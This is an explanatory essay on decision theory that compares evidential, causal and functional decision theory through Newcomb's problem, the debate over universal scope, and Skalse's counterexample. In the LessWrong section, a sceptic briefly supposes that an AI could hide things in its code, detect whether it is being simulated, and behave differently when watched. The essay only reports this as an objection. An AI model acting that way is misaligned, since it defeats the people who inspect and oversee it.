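# Must a decision theory work for every problem, and can real cases replace puzzles in testing it?

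## What is a decision theory, and what is the dispute about testing one?

A decision theory is a rule for picking the rational action from those open to an agent, given the agent's beliefs and preferences. Decision theory is studied in philosophy, economics and statistics, and it concerns how agents ought to choose, which may differ from how people do choose. Philosophers usually test decision theories on invented problems. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice and set the prizes accordingly. Critics want to test theories on real decisions instead. Defenders answer that a correct theory must work for every problem, and that puzzles reveal faults that would take a very long time to find using ordinary decisions.

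### Expected utility

Most decision theories share one formula. For each action, the agent lists the possible outcomes and gives each a utility, a number for how much she values it. She multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome if she takes the action, then adds the results to get the action's expected utility. The rational action is the one with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the formula with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that passing is worth 100 to her, the effort of studying is worth -10, and her probability of passing is 0.8 if she studies and 0.4 if she does not.

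- Studying: 0.8 × (100 − 10) + 0.2 × (0 − 10) = 70
- Not studying: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

She should study. Someone might argue that she may as well go to bed, because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. This is an argument from dominance. One action dominates another if it turns out better whatever the state of the world. The argument fails here because the state, passing or failing, depends on whether she studies. Dominance is a safe guide only when the states do not depend on the act. Decision theorists agree on this but disagree about what "depend" means.

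### What goes in the probability slot

The formula for an action *a* with possible outcomes *o* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

and everything turns on the word "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, present three theories as three readings of it. The theories do not differ about how to value outcomes or about whether to maximise expected utility. They differ only in which probabilities they put in the slot.

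Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability, P(*o* | *a*), the probability of the outcome given that the agent takes the action. An action's value therefore depends on everything it is evidence for, including what it does not cause.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it would cause. One common way to formalise this, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses a diagram of what causes what. The agent sets her action in the diagram, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability CDT uses for each outcome *o* of an action *a* is then P(*o* | do(*a*)), where "do" marks that intervention.

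An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how the two differ. Someone can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, we may suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But taking the $1 does not cause the stranger to be there. If she had taken it on an ordinary day, she would have had $99 less than if she had taken the $100.

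With a small change, the student's case can also separate the theories. Suppose that last-minute studying does nothing for anyone's marks. The gap between 0.8 and 0.4 exists because the conscientious students who have kept up all year are also the ones who study the night before. A student who follows EDT, with only those frequencies to go on, still gets 70 for studying against 40 for not studying. She studies, since doing so would be good news about what kind of student she is. A student who follows CDT reasons that her chance of passing is some fixed *p* either way. Studying is worth 100*p* − 10 and not studying is worth 100*p*, so she doesn't study. Some defenders of EDT think this example makes it look sillier than it is. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who reflects on her own beliefs and desires often already has the evidence that her act would supply. A student who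 knows how well she has kept up learns nothing more about it from choosing to study.

In functional decision theory (FDT), the "if" has a third meaning. The agent treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure that may also run outside her own head, in a twin who reasons exactly as she does or in the mind of someone simulating her. When she considers acting differently, she supposes that the procedure gives a different output everywhere it runs. The slot holds P(*o* | do(procedure outputs *a*)). Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can expect 7336 on the other. The conscientious student's good marks are not a copy of her decision procedure, so in her case FDT gives the same answer as CDT, and she goes to bed.

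FDT is the successor of timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky (2010) proposed in *Timeless Decision Theory* as an alternative for people dissatisfied with both EDT and CDT. Its standing among philosophers is weaker than that of the other two. A referee of the 2017 paper recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory* recommending major revisions before the journal's editors rejected it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a large gap in the theory. Their formula needs a diagram of what depends on the procedure's output, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. CDT also needs a diagram, but the methods for working out causes from observation and experiment are much more developed.

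In many decisions, an action is correlated with other things only because it causes them, so all three theories give the same expected utilities. Telling the theories apart requires a problem in which an action is a sign of something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already examined her and forecast her choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box and leaving the box empty if it expected her to two-box. The predictor is usually right. The agent knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

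| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For simplicity, let a dollar be worth one unit of utility, and let *R* be the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever choice the agent makes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through the case in these terms. Under EDT, each choice is evidence about the contents of the opaque box:

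- One-boxing: *R* × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − *R*) × 1,001,000 + *R* × 1,000

With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $900,000. Two-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore one-boxes and gives up the $1,000.

Under CDT, the choice has no bearing on a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is there. It is the same *p* for both options:

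- One-boxing: *p* × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is and however good the predictor is. This is the student's dominance argument again, but causal decision theorists hold that it is sound this time because the act has no causal effect on what is in the box.

The predictor does not have to be uncanny for the two theories to part. An agent who follows EDT takes one box when

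*R* × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000

which rearranges to 2*R* × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000, or *R* > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is so low because the opaque prize is a thousand times the visible one. If it were only ten times as large, the threshold would be 0.55. Nozick himself thought that the accuracy had to be close to certainty for people to disagree, and presumed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks that he was wrong about people, and that many would take one box even then.

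These numbers can be used only if *R* is the agent's own probability, given everything she knows, including facts about herself. The predictor might be right about 90% of people, but if the agent has reason to think she is in the other 10%, she can't rely on that figure. Neal defines the problem so that nothing the agent knows should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy for either choice.

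FDT gives the same answer as EDT, but for a different reason. If the predictor works by modelling the agent's reasoning, it has in effect already run her decision procedure, so supposing a different output means supposing a different prediction too. Yudkowsky and Soares set the predictor's accuracy at 99% and get expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing; at 90%, the figures would be the same as EDT's. If the predictor instead relied on an outward sign that merely correlates with one-boxing, such as a taste for popcorn, it would not have run her procedure, and FDT would recommend two-boxing, as CDT does.

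One-boxers tend to leave with more money. Most causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it counts against their theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, and that an agent who took one box would still have done better by taking both.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a puzzle case, an invented decision problem whose author stipulates the probabilities and payoffs so that rival theories disagree. Decision theorists have long used such cases, and according to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), they use them to probe intuitions about whether a rational agent should go by the evidence an action provides or by its causal effects. A practical test would instead apply a theory to decisions that people or machines actually face and judge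 it by the results.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The arguments for and against practical tests came up in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The thread was under a post called *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which was online by 25 May 2012 and offered new puzzles where agents who follow TDT seem to earn less than agents who follow CDT. The commenters were writing quick replies, so their positions are stated less carefully than they would be in a published paper.

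The thread moved from the post's puzzles to whether such puzzles were worth studying. One user dismissed the forum's decision theories because they solved no real problem in which causes behave normally. Another replied that Newcomb's problem is just an abstraction of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Economists and biologists take that problem seriously. Others claimed that everyday dealings already have the same structure.

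One user, asked for a real-world example, suggested negotiations with parties who can read an AI's source code. A sceptic replied that the code might be too tangled for anyone to understand, or might depend on a vast store of numbers whose relevant parts no reader could pick out. An AI able to hide things in its code could also check whether it was running on its own hardware or in someone's simulation, and behave differently in each. The sceptic wanted the forum to stop inventing all-knowing predictors and name real problems on which two AIs would decide differently because they disagreed about Newcomb's problem. Someone offered the example of a stock-trading program that starts up in a market already full of near-identical copies of itself, and does worse if it fails to use its own choices to predict theirs.

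The sceptic did not see the relevance and repeated the complaint that Newcomb-like problems are the wrong place to test decision theories because they are neither realistic nor relevant. In the sceptic's view, researchers should formalise the theories, program them, and test them on real problems.

The reply was that a good decision theory "ought to be universal" and must both work and be correct. On this view, Newcomb's problem matters even if nobody ever faces it, because CDT, the commonly accepted theory, fails badly on it, which points to a deeper flaw in the model. That flaw would be much harder to find by repeatedly testing the theory on real-world problems.

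The sceptic replied that humans evolved intelligence without facing Newcomb-like problems and still disagree about how to solve them. Human minds do not get every problem right, so the sceptic saw no reason to expect this of an AI, especially one that people improve step by step from modest beginnings. The sceptic would rather have help with the economy, or with what to eat for dinner. Supporters of the new theories seemed to assume that the easy problems were already solved, but the sceptic saw very little evidence for that, since the existing theories did not obviously settle even the choice of a meal. Without programs, the sceptic thought, asking what a theory would do in an abstract situation was hand-waving. The sceptic suspected that people liked these puzzles because they are easy to state and to argue about online. The sceptic also asked for an example of a practical problem that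 TDT would fail to solve because it had failed on one of the puzzles.

Another user took a position between the two. Abstracting away from real problems helps to isolate a particular difficulty and makes theoretical progress easier, but researchers may end up with problems that no longer resemble the ones people face. Because people have little besides intuition to judge how much abstraction is too much, this user thought it reasonable for them to disagree and pursue different approaches.

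### Two questions, and two meanings of "universal"

The reply to the sceptic conflates two claims. The first is that a decision theory has to be right in every problem, including problems nobody will ever face. The second is that puzzle cases are better than repeated practical trials at showing where a theory goes wrong.

Neither claim implies the other. Someone could insist that a theory must cover every problem and still think that the quickest way to find its faults is to program it and put it to use. Someone else might want a rule only for pricing insurance and still check it against invented cases, because they isolate one assumption at a time. The sceptic's remark that human minds are not universal is about the first claim, and the demand for programs and real problems is about the second.

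"Universal" is ambiguous. It can mean universal scope, where the theory gives a correct verdict in every coherent decision problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this view, holding that decision theory should address all possible decision problems, not only realistic ones. The sceptic also took the word to mean giving the right solution to every problem.

Working for every problem can also mean universal superiority, the stronger demand that no other theory outperforms this one in any problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind reader who gives an agent $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent follows EDT. Agents who follow CDT or FDT do not get the money, and no choice they make in the situation would change that. Their theories therefore lack universal superiority, but the agents may have made no mistake, and their theories could still have universal scope. *A General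 Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a recipe for building a problem case against any decision theory and presents this as a possible reason to think that no theory can avoid being outperformed. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise grant that no theory outperforms all others in all settings, but they hope for one that does so wherever the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior.

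The forum reply demands that a theory be correct and that it work, which fits either meaning. The puzzles in *Problematic Problems for TDT* bear most directly on superiority. In them, agents who follow TDT end up with less money than agents who follow CDT, but concluding that the TDT agents chose wrongly requires a further argument.

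## Must a correct decision theory apply to every possible problem?

Four arguments support the demand for universal scope, and some of them prove more than others.

### The case for universal scope

The simplest argument that it must is that a single exception refutes the claim that rational agents always choose as CDT recommends, however rarely anyone meets that exception. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, takes two definitions of such exceptions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A decision problem weakly falsifies a theory if an agent can go against the theory there without being irrational. It strictly falsifies the theory if an agent who obeys the theory there cannot be rational. Neither definition depends on how often the problem comes up. Newcomb's problem strictly falsifies CDT if taking both boxes is irrational, and EDT if taking one box is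 irrational.

A counterexample refutes a universal claim, but only as firmly as we can trust the verdict on the case. In decision theory, that verdict is a judgement about what would be rational, and people who have thought hard about Newcomb's problem judge it differently. Scientists overfit when they match a model so closely to their data that it captures the errors too, and Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that moral philosophers are prone to the same mistake. A decision theorist who rewrites a rule to match every intuition about every case could also be making it.

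Another argument for universal scope is that an agent does not know in advance which problems she will meet, so she needs a rule that covers whatever turns up. This is a good reason to want a rule for every problem she might meet, but some coherent problems will never arise, and it gives no reason for a theory to handle those. She might also have to accept a worse result on one problem to do better on another. A commenter in *How can we compare decision theories?*, another LessWrong discussion, suggested that it may be necessary to pick a theory that does poorly on Newcomb's problem if it does better on similar-looking problems that are more common.

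That suggestion needs an account of which problems are common. The original poster asked whether anyone had a good formal account of the problems an agent is likely to face, and nobody produced one that satisfied the others. One commenter wanted the theory that is best under the true distribution of possible futures. Another replied that there is no true distribution, because probabilities depend on what the agent knows. If so, two agents with different information could disagree about which problems a theory has to get right.

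Anyone who restricts a decision theory to certain problems has to say where the boundary falls and why. "Realistic problems only" is a poor boundary, since the same table of acts and payoffs can describe a story about a mind reader or a deal between two firms. Restricting the theory to the problems it gets right is worse, because even an arbitrary rule such as "choose whichever option comes first on the list" would then count as flawless, with its scope limited to problems in which the first option is best.

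The last argument is about limits. In *How can we compare decision theories?*, a commenter conceded that nobody will ever be justified in believing that she faces the literal Newcomb's problem. But people often face probabilistic variants of it, the commenter claimed, and a theory that does well on those will imply one-boxing as the variants approach the original. Whether such variants are common is a separate matter. The reasoning from mild cases to the extreme one can be checked with the payoffs already given. Under EDT, one-boxing beats two-boxing by

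2*R* × 1,000,000 − 1,001,000

which comes to $199,000 when the predictor is right 60% of the time, $799,000 at 90%, $979,000 at 99% and $999,000 at 100%. Nothing jumps at the end. It would be strange to take one box at 99% and both at 100%.

CDT also passes this check, since two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whether the predictor is 60%, 99% or 100% accurate. Someone who presumes, as Nozick does, that everyone would take both boxes at 60%, and who thinks the dominance argument is the reason, can run the limit argument in the other direction and take both boxes from a perfect predictor. The argument therefore shows that an agent's views of the fantastic case and the mild ones should agree, but not which theory is right. Someone who dismisses the fantastic case still has to decide about the mild ones.

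Even this holds only where the right answer changes smoothly, and sometimes it doesn't. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the book that gave expected utility theory its standard set of axioms, asks the reader to choose any income below $100,000 a year. If incomes come in whole cents, the best choice is $99,999.99. If they come in tenths of a cent, it is $99,999.999. The rule "take the best option" gives an answer however small the unit is, but it gives none in the limiting case, where there is no smallest unit, because whatever income the reader names, a higher one is available.

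Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, describes an example from voting theory. A majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves the group with no consistent ranking. Simulations suggested that such cycles become more likely as the number of voters grows, but they assumed that every possible ranking of the options was equally common among voters. Christian List later proved that suitable systematic departures from that assumption, however slight, make the probability of a cycle approach zero as the number of voters grows. Roussos calls this a knife-edge result. Before extending a rule to an extreme case, someone has to check that the result does not depend on an assumption holding exactly. Newcomb's problem passes this check for the assumption about the predictor's accuracy.

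### Decision theories as models

Roussos rejects the picture behind the first argument. His subject is formal work on rational belief and choice, especially work that represents beliefs as probabilities, and he thinks that the people who do it are best understood as building models. He introduces the idea with the fish in a pond. Let *N* be the number of fish as a fraction of what the pond can hold. A modeller might predict next week's number from this week's with

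*N*(next week) = 4 × *N* × (1 − *N*)

A fish population at 0.2 of the pond's capacity grows to 0.64 and then to about 0.92, before crowding cuts it to about 0.29. The equation leaves out fishing and treats all fish as alike, and the 4 comes from observing this one pond. Finding a pond where the equation fails does not refute it, because nobody said it described every pond.

Scientists can even use models that contradict each other. To study waves and currents, they treat water as a continuous medium that cannot be compressed. To study how a drop of ink spreads, they treat water as a collection of separate moving particles. Roussos, who takes the example from the philosopher Paul Teller, says that neither model is the definitive account of water and that we understand water better by having both. He expects that we will similarly have several models of rationality, each with its own purpose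 and a limited domain.

His main reason is that the standard theory is full of falsehoods. If an agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability in their usual form, she is logically omniscient: she is certain of every logical truth and sees everything that follows from what she believes. Savage noticed that a person who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply could give the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. Roussos points out that mathematicians were not irrational to be unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone proved it.

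If a decision theory must apply to every problem, assuming logical omniscience produces counterexamples that need no mind reader. Suppose that a ticket costs $5 and pays $100 if the ten-thousandth digit of π is a 7. A woman with no computer and a minute to decide might reasonably treat the ten digits as equally likely, value the ticket at $10 and buy it. A logically omniscient agent would already know whether the ticket is worth $100 or nothing. EDT and CDT cannot represent the woman's uncertainty when they use ordinary probabilities. FDT has the further problem that it requires the agent to suppose that a fixed procedure gives an output it does not give. This is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336, which a logically omniscient agent would give a probability of zero.

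Roussos therefore offers a choice between treating the formalism as a theory and treating it as a model. Someone who treats it as a theory, to be read literally and judged by whether it is true, must hold either that every such assumption is a requirement of rationality or that the theory is false. A modeller can treat some assumptions as requirements and others as simplifications. Nobody should be more confident that Sonya is an activist and an accountant than that she is an accountant, so the assumption that agents avoid this error expresses a requirement. The assumption that the agent sees every logical consequence simplifies the mathematics, and the modeller should tell users to ignore results that depend on it. Roussos argues that a theorist who tries to avoid the choice by covering only agents whose beliefs really are complete and precise has restricted the theory's domain, and so has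 become a modeller.

For a modeller, a counterexample counts directly against a model only if it falls within the model's domain. A counterexample from outside the domain can still count indirectly, if a rival model does better at the purpose they share and also covers more. Defenders of FDT could accept this and still use Newcomb's problem against CDT. They say their theory agrees with CDT about ordinary causes and effects and also handles predictors.

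The comparison with water also fits some disputes better than others. The two models of water are used for different questions, one about waves and one about ink, but EDT and CDT imply opposite answers to the same question, whether to take one box or two. Unless someone finds separate purposes for them, at least one is wrong about that case. Roussos claims only that no single piece of modelling is likely to produce laws without exceptions. He does not say whether inquiry will end in a single true theory of rational belief or in a collection of models.

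Titelbaum (2021), in *Normative Modeling*, identifies three elements in any model: a framework, an interpretation and a domain of applicability. For expected utility, the framework is the mathematics of probabilities and utilities. The interpretation is what the symbols stand for, which the mathematics alone cannot settle. Kim remarks that the set decision theorists use for states of the world could just as well stand for the trees in a forest. The domain is the set of problems to which the results apply. It matters most to the question of universal scope, because decision theorists often leave it unstated.

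### What a model can justify

It is not obvious why anyone should follow the recommendations of a model that contains falsehoods. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, contrast models with ordinary arguments. For example, someone who ought to live healthily, and cannot do so without exercise, ought to exercise. This argument supports its conclusion only if its premises, including the one about exercise, are true. But expected utility theory, for instance, assumes that whenever an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Real preferences are not that fine-grained, but theorists make the assumption because it is mathematically convenient.

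Beck and Jahn tentatively suggest that such models work by extending verdicts we can already justify. The model has to reproduce many of these verdicts from a few assumptions, which reveals a pattern. When we are unsure about a new case, we have some reason to accept a verdict that fits the pattern. One of their examples is a study in which people ranked medical treatments. Some treatments added a fixed number of years of life, and others might add years or might kill the patient at once. The researchers first modelled how each person chose, then derived an expected utility model of how that person should have chosen. On Beck and Jahn's account, a participant has reason to follow this second model on the hard comparisons only if it already matches her settled judgements on many easier ones. They think the resulting guidance is fairly weak, and weaker than the guidance a good argument provides.

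Newcomb's problem shows that matching undisputed verdicts can be weak support for a decision theory. EDT, CDT and FDT agree about most everyday choices, so all three match most of those verdicts, but they generalize differently to disputed cases. Beck and Jahn leave open what to do when models conflict like this. Roussos objects more fundamentally that fitting known cases does not show where a model will remain reliable. Beck and Jahn's account gives no way to identify the limits of a model's domain.

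### Small worlds

Savage had faced the same problem decades earlier. In one of his examples, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, still in its shell. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two states of the egg and three acts give six consequences to compare, from a six-egg omelette to five ruined eggs.

The example grows once one considers what happens next. If the omelette is spoiled, the man could have toast or take the family to a restaurant, so "break it into the bowl" becomes several plans. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leaves a person with a single decision, which is to choose now how to act for the rest of her life in every possible circumstance. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could come close to doing it. People cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess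 that way, so they confine their attention to a small world, a simplified problem in which they can plan for every outcome in advance. Savage could not say how to choose a small world. He thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience, although in practice people largely agree on it.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes Savage to have restricted his theory to small worlds, and criticises economists who treat it as the rational way to make every decision. He compares them to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole surface of the earth. That geometry is accurate enough for a triangle drawn in a field, but the angles of a triangle that covers a large part of the globe add up to much more than 180 degrees. Binmore accepts the restriction because Savage's axioms require only consistency. Before they can apply, the agent has to imagine every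 piece of information she might receive, ask what she would then believe, and adjust these beliefs until they are consistent, which she can do only if the possibilities are few.

Binmore reads too much into Savage's famous phrase. Savage was ridiculing the task of planning a whole life because people can't do it, but he still thought the principle of looking ahead was the proper subject for his theory. Kim uses a similar point to argue against requiring all of a person's beliefs and desires to fit one enormous decision problem. Each state in that problem would be a complete history of the world, past and future. Nobody can evaluate choices in such terms, and people are not obliged to do what they cannot. But a rule could apply universally without combining every problem into one, by giving the right answer to each small problem separately.

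Savage's restriction to small worlds also does not exclude puzzle cases. Binmore says that a game is a small world almost by definition, and the same is true of Newcomb's problem, whose author has listed every possibility. Large worlds include careers and financial markets, so the restriction tends to exclude real decisions instead.

Newcomb's problem does show how much depends on the choice of small world. In Savage's formula, each state's probability stays the same whichever act the agent is considering. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and we compare two ways of listing the states.

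| States in the small world | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The million is there (probability *p*), or it is not | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| The prediction is right (probability 0.9), or it is wrong | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The boxes and the money are the same in both rows, but the formula favours two-boxing in the first and one-boxing in the second. A causal decision theorist will insist on the first row, because the agent's choice cannot affect what is in the box but does affect whether the prediction turns out right. That is a good reason only for someone who already thinks causes are what matter. Kim proposes that the agent's goal settles what is relevant to a decision, but this does not help here, since both sides want the money.

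### How would an agent know that it had left the domain?

A surveyor can find out that a triangle is too large for Euclidean geometry by measuring its angles. If decision theories have limited domains, an agent needs a similar way to tell when a problem falls outside a theory's domain.

Binmore's candidate is surprise, when something happens that was not on the agent's list of possibilities, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and she learns that her small world was too small. He proposes that she then keep her old probabilities and give each new possibility a range of probabilities consistent with them. For example, if an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown mixture, the probability of drawing a white ball could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Binmore would value bets on white using some average of those two extremes.

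But surprise comes after the decision, and sometimes it never comes. A woman who follows CDT and takes both boxes from a predictor who is right 90% of the time will probably find $1,000, as she expected. She had already considered every possible outcome. If Newcomb's problem lies outside CDT's domain, her experience gives her no evidence of it.

She could instead check whether her choice is evidence of something it does not cause. This test would flag Newcomb's problem, but it would also flag the case of a student whose last-minute studying only shows that she is conscientious. Under CDT, the student should go to bed, and many people who take one box in Newcomb's problem agree. A better test would have to separate the two cases, perhaps by checking whether someone has modelled the agent's reasoning. She would then have rules for when to follow CDT and when not to, which together make a new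 decision theory with a wider scope. If a modeller can state the limits of all her models, and has a model for every kind of problem, then her models together form a universal theory.

She can avoid this by denying that anyone can state the boundaries. That position is consistent, and it was roughly Savage's view of small worlds, but it leaves her with less to say to someone who asks for a theory in the form of a program, as the sceptic on LessWrong did. A programmer could train a system on many examples of good judgement, but then nobody could say where the system's domain ended. Roussos notes that Beck and Jahn's account would allow even an opaque machine-learning model of this kind to count as a successful normative model.

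### Standards, procedures and ideal agents

Distinguishing a standard of right choice from a procedure for choosing resolves part of the disagreement. A standard settles which act is rational, while a procedure gives steps an agent can follow to choose one. The best move in a chess position is still the best even if no one can calculate it, and good players look for it with rules of thumb. Kim cites the philosopher Philip Pettit for the view that expected utility theory is a canon, or standard for checking decisions, rather than a calculus for making them. Savage mainly wanted to use his axioms to check his own decisions for consistency. In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica similarly defends using an ideal agent's performance as an upper bound against which researchers can compare real decisions, even though no single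 framework is likely to describe how people should make all of them.

The sceptic complains that existing theories do not settle what to eat for dinner. This would be a fair objection to a theory offered as a procedure for making decisions. But it does not show that expected utility is the wrong standard for judging the choice of dinner, and a standard can apply to every problem even if no procedure does.

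Decision theories also differ in the agents they are about. An idealised theory is about agents with unlimited time, memory and computing power, while a realistic theory is about agents who have to stop thinking at some point. Kim mentions two versions of the realistic kind. One counts the time and effort of deliberation as part of the decision. In the other, due to the economist Herbert Simon, the agent should settle for something good enough. In the bet on π, an idealised agent computes the digit, while a realistic theory has to give the woman with a minute to spare a way to judge whether $5 is a good price. Both theories could cover every problem, because they are about different agents. The falsehoods that Roussos lists are therefore a serious objection to anyone who reads the idealised theory as advice for people, but a lesser one to anyone who presents it as a standard for ideal agents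 and admits that people need something more.

Neither distinction settles Newcomb's problem. The arithmetic is easy to do by hand, so unlimited computing power would not help an agent solve it. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which choice is right, and a better procedure for finding the right choice would not resolve that disagreement.

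## Can one theory do best in every problem?

One way to settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem would be to find a theory that does at least as well as every rival in every problem. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, by Joar Skalse of Oxford University, argues that no such theory exists.

### A box that depends on a theory's advice

Let X be any decision theory. An agent may take one of two boxes, but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. Whoever prepared the opaque box worked out whether X permits taking it in this problem, then put in $2,000 if X forbids taking it and nothing if X permits it. The agent knows all this. Skalse assumes that a theory always permits at least one option, so X permits taking only the transparent box, only the opaque box, or either one.

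| X permits | Opaque box holds | X's follower gets | A rival theory can recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | The opaque box, for $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | The transparent box, for $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | The transparent box, for $1,000 |

If X permits either box, a follower may happen to pick the transparent one and do as well as the rival, but X does not require her to. Adding a special rule for this problem doesn't help, because the patched theory is a new theory, and someone can prepare a new box based on what it recommends.

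CDT's advice depends on the agent's probabilities, so to apply the construction to CDT, whoever fills the box must take those into account too. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the opaque box holds $2,000. Under CDT, the expected value of the opaque box is 2,000*p* and that of the transparent one is 1,000.

- If *p* is 0.3, the opaque box is worth 600 to her. CDT forbids it, so it holds $2,000, and she leaves with $1,000.
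- If *p* is 0.7, it is worth 1,400. CDT tells her to take it, so it is empty, and she leaves with nothing.
- If *p* is exactly 0.5, CDT permits either box, so the opaque one is empty.

Her problem is worse if she can work out what she should do under CDT. If she becomes certain that the box is full, then under CDT she should take it, which means that it is empty. If she becomes certain that it is empty, then under CDT she should not take it, which means that it is full.

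EDT and FDT avoid this instability. An agent who knows that she follows EDT treats taking the opaque box as proof that EDT permits that choice, and therefore that the box is empty. An agent who follows FDT supposes that her procedure outputs "opaque", which also implies an empty box. Both theories therefore recommend the transparent box, and their followers earn $1,000. But the opaque box then holds $2,000, which someone following the crude rule "always take the opaque box" would collect.

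Everyone who faces these boxes finds the same contents, so causal decision theorists cannot excuse earning less here as they usually do in Newcomb's problem, by saying that the predictor offers one-boxers better prizes. Whoever fills the box also only has to work out what X recommends, not predict the agent, and the agent must be able to work that out herself to use X.

### Different problems, or the right choice for less money

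Skalse considers the reply that followers of X and of its rival Y do not face the same problem. The boxes are identical and the agents see the same things, but an agent who knows which theory she follows can draw conclusions about her own choice, so the two agents may assign different probabilities to the same propositions. If two agents face the same problem only when their beliefs match, then Y has not done better than X in the same problem.

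This reply also affects Newcomb's problem. Suppose a follower of EDT and a follower of CDT each know their own theory. Each can then foresee her choice and infer what the predictor put in the box, so their beliefs differ, and they too face different problems. A causal decision theorist might welcome that result, but defenders of FDT would lose one of their main arguments, the claim that their theory outperforms CDT in the same situation.

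Another reply is that X is right even though it earns less. Refusing a lottery ticket can be sensible even if the ticket would have won, though the comparison is imperfect because Skalse's agent has information that settles what is in the box. A better defence is that X's followers get $1,000 if X recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one, so X should recommend the transparent one. FDT reasons this way. But Y's follower, facing an identical box, takes $2,000 from it and has hardly made a mistake. So the rational act would depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse cannot see how to spell this out, and suspects it amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

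The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that irrational people sometimes do better. He gives the example of a man who would irrationally refuse to pay a blackmailer, which leaves the blackmailer no reason to threaten him. But the blackmailer is reacting to what the man is like, whereas nobody in Skalse's problem reacts to the agent. It is also disputed whether earnings measure rationality at all.

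### What makes a problem fair?

The remaining reply is that the problem is unfair. A fair problem pays two agents the same if they would choose alike in every situation that affects the payoffs, whatever theories they follow. The mind reader who pays only followers of EDT violates this condition. Newcomb's problem meets it, since someone who one-boxes on a whim is as likely to find the million as someone who one-boxes on principle, provided the predictor forecasts both equally well.

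Skalse's problem also passes. Its description mentions theory X, but the payoff depends only on which box the agent takes, and anyone can set it up without knowing what theory she follows. So even among fair problems, no theory is always best. A critic could ban problems that mention a theory, but the original post in *How can we compare decision theories?* describes a problem that need not mention any theory. If theories A and B differ, they give different answers to some problem. Someone simulates the agent in that problem and puts $1,000,000 in an envelope only if the simulated agent chooses as B would. The real agent may then take that envelope or another containing $1,000. Followers of A will find the first envelope empty, so they can get at most $1,000.

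A commenter objected that the simulated agent loses because she lacks information, which is not the theory's fault. She does not know what her choice will be used for, and if she did, she would take it into account. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 LessWrong post defending FDT, requires the agent to have this information. She must know everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations of her there might be. The simulators may see her choices but not her theory. Skalse's problem satisfies these rules too. The post claims only that FDT wins many of the problems they allow.

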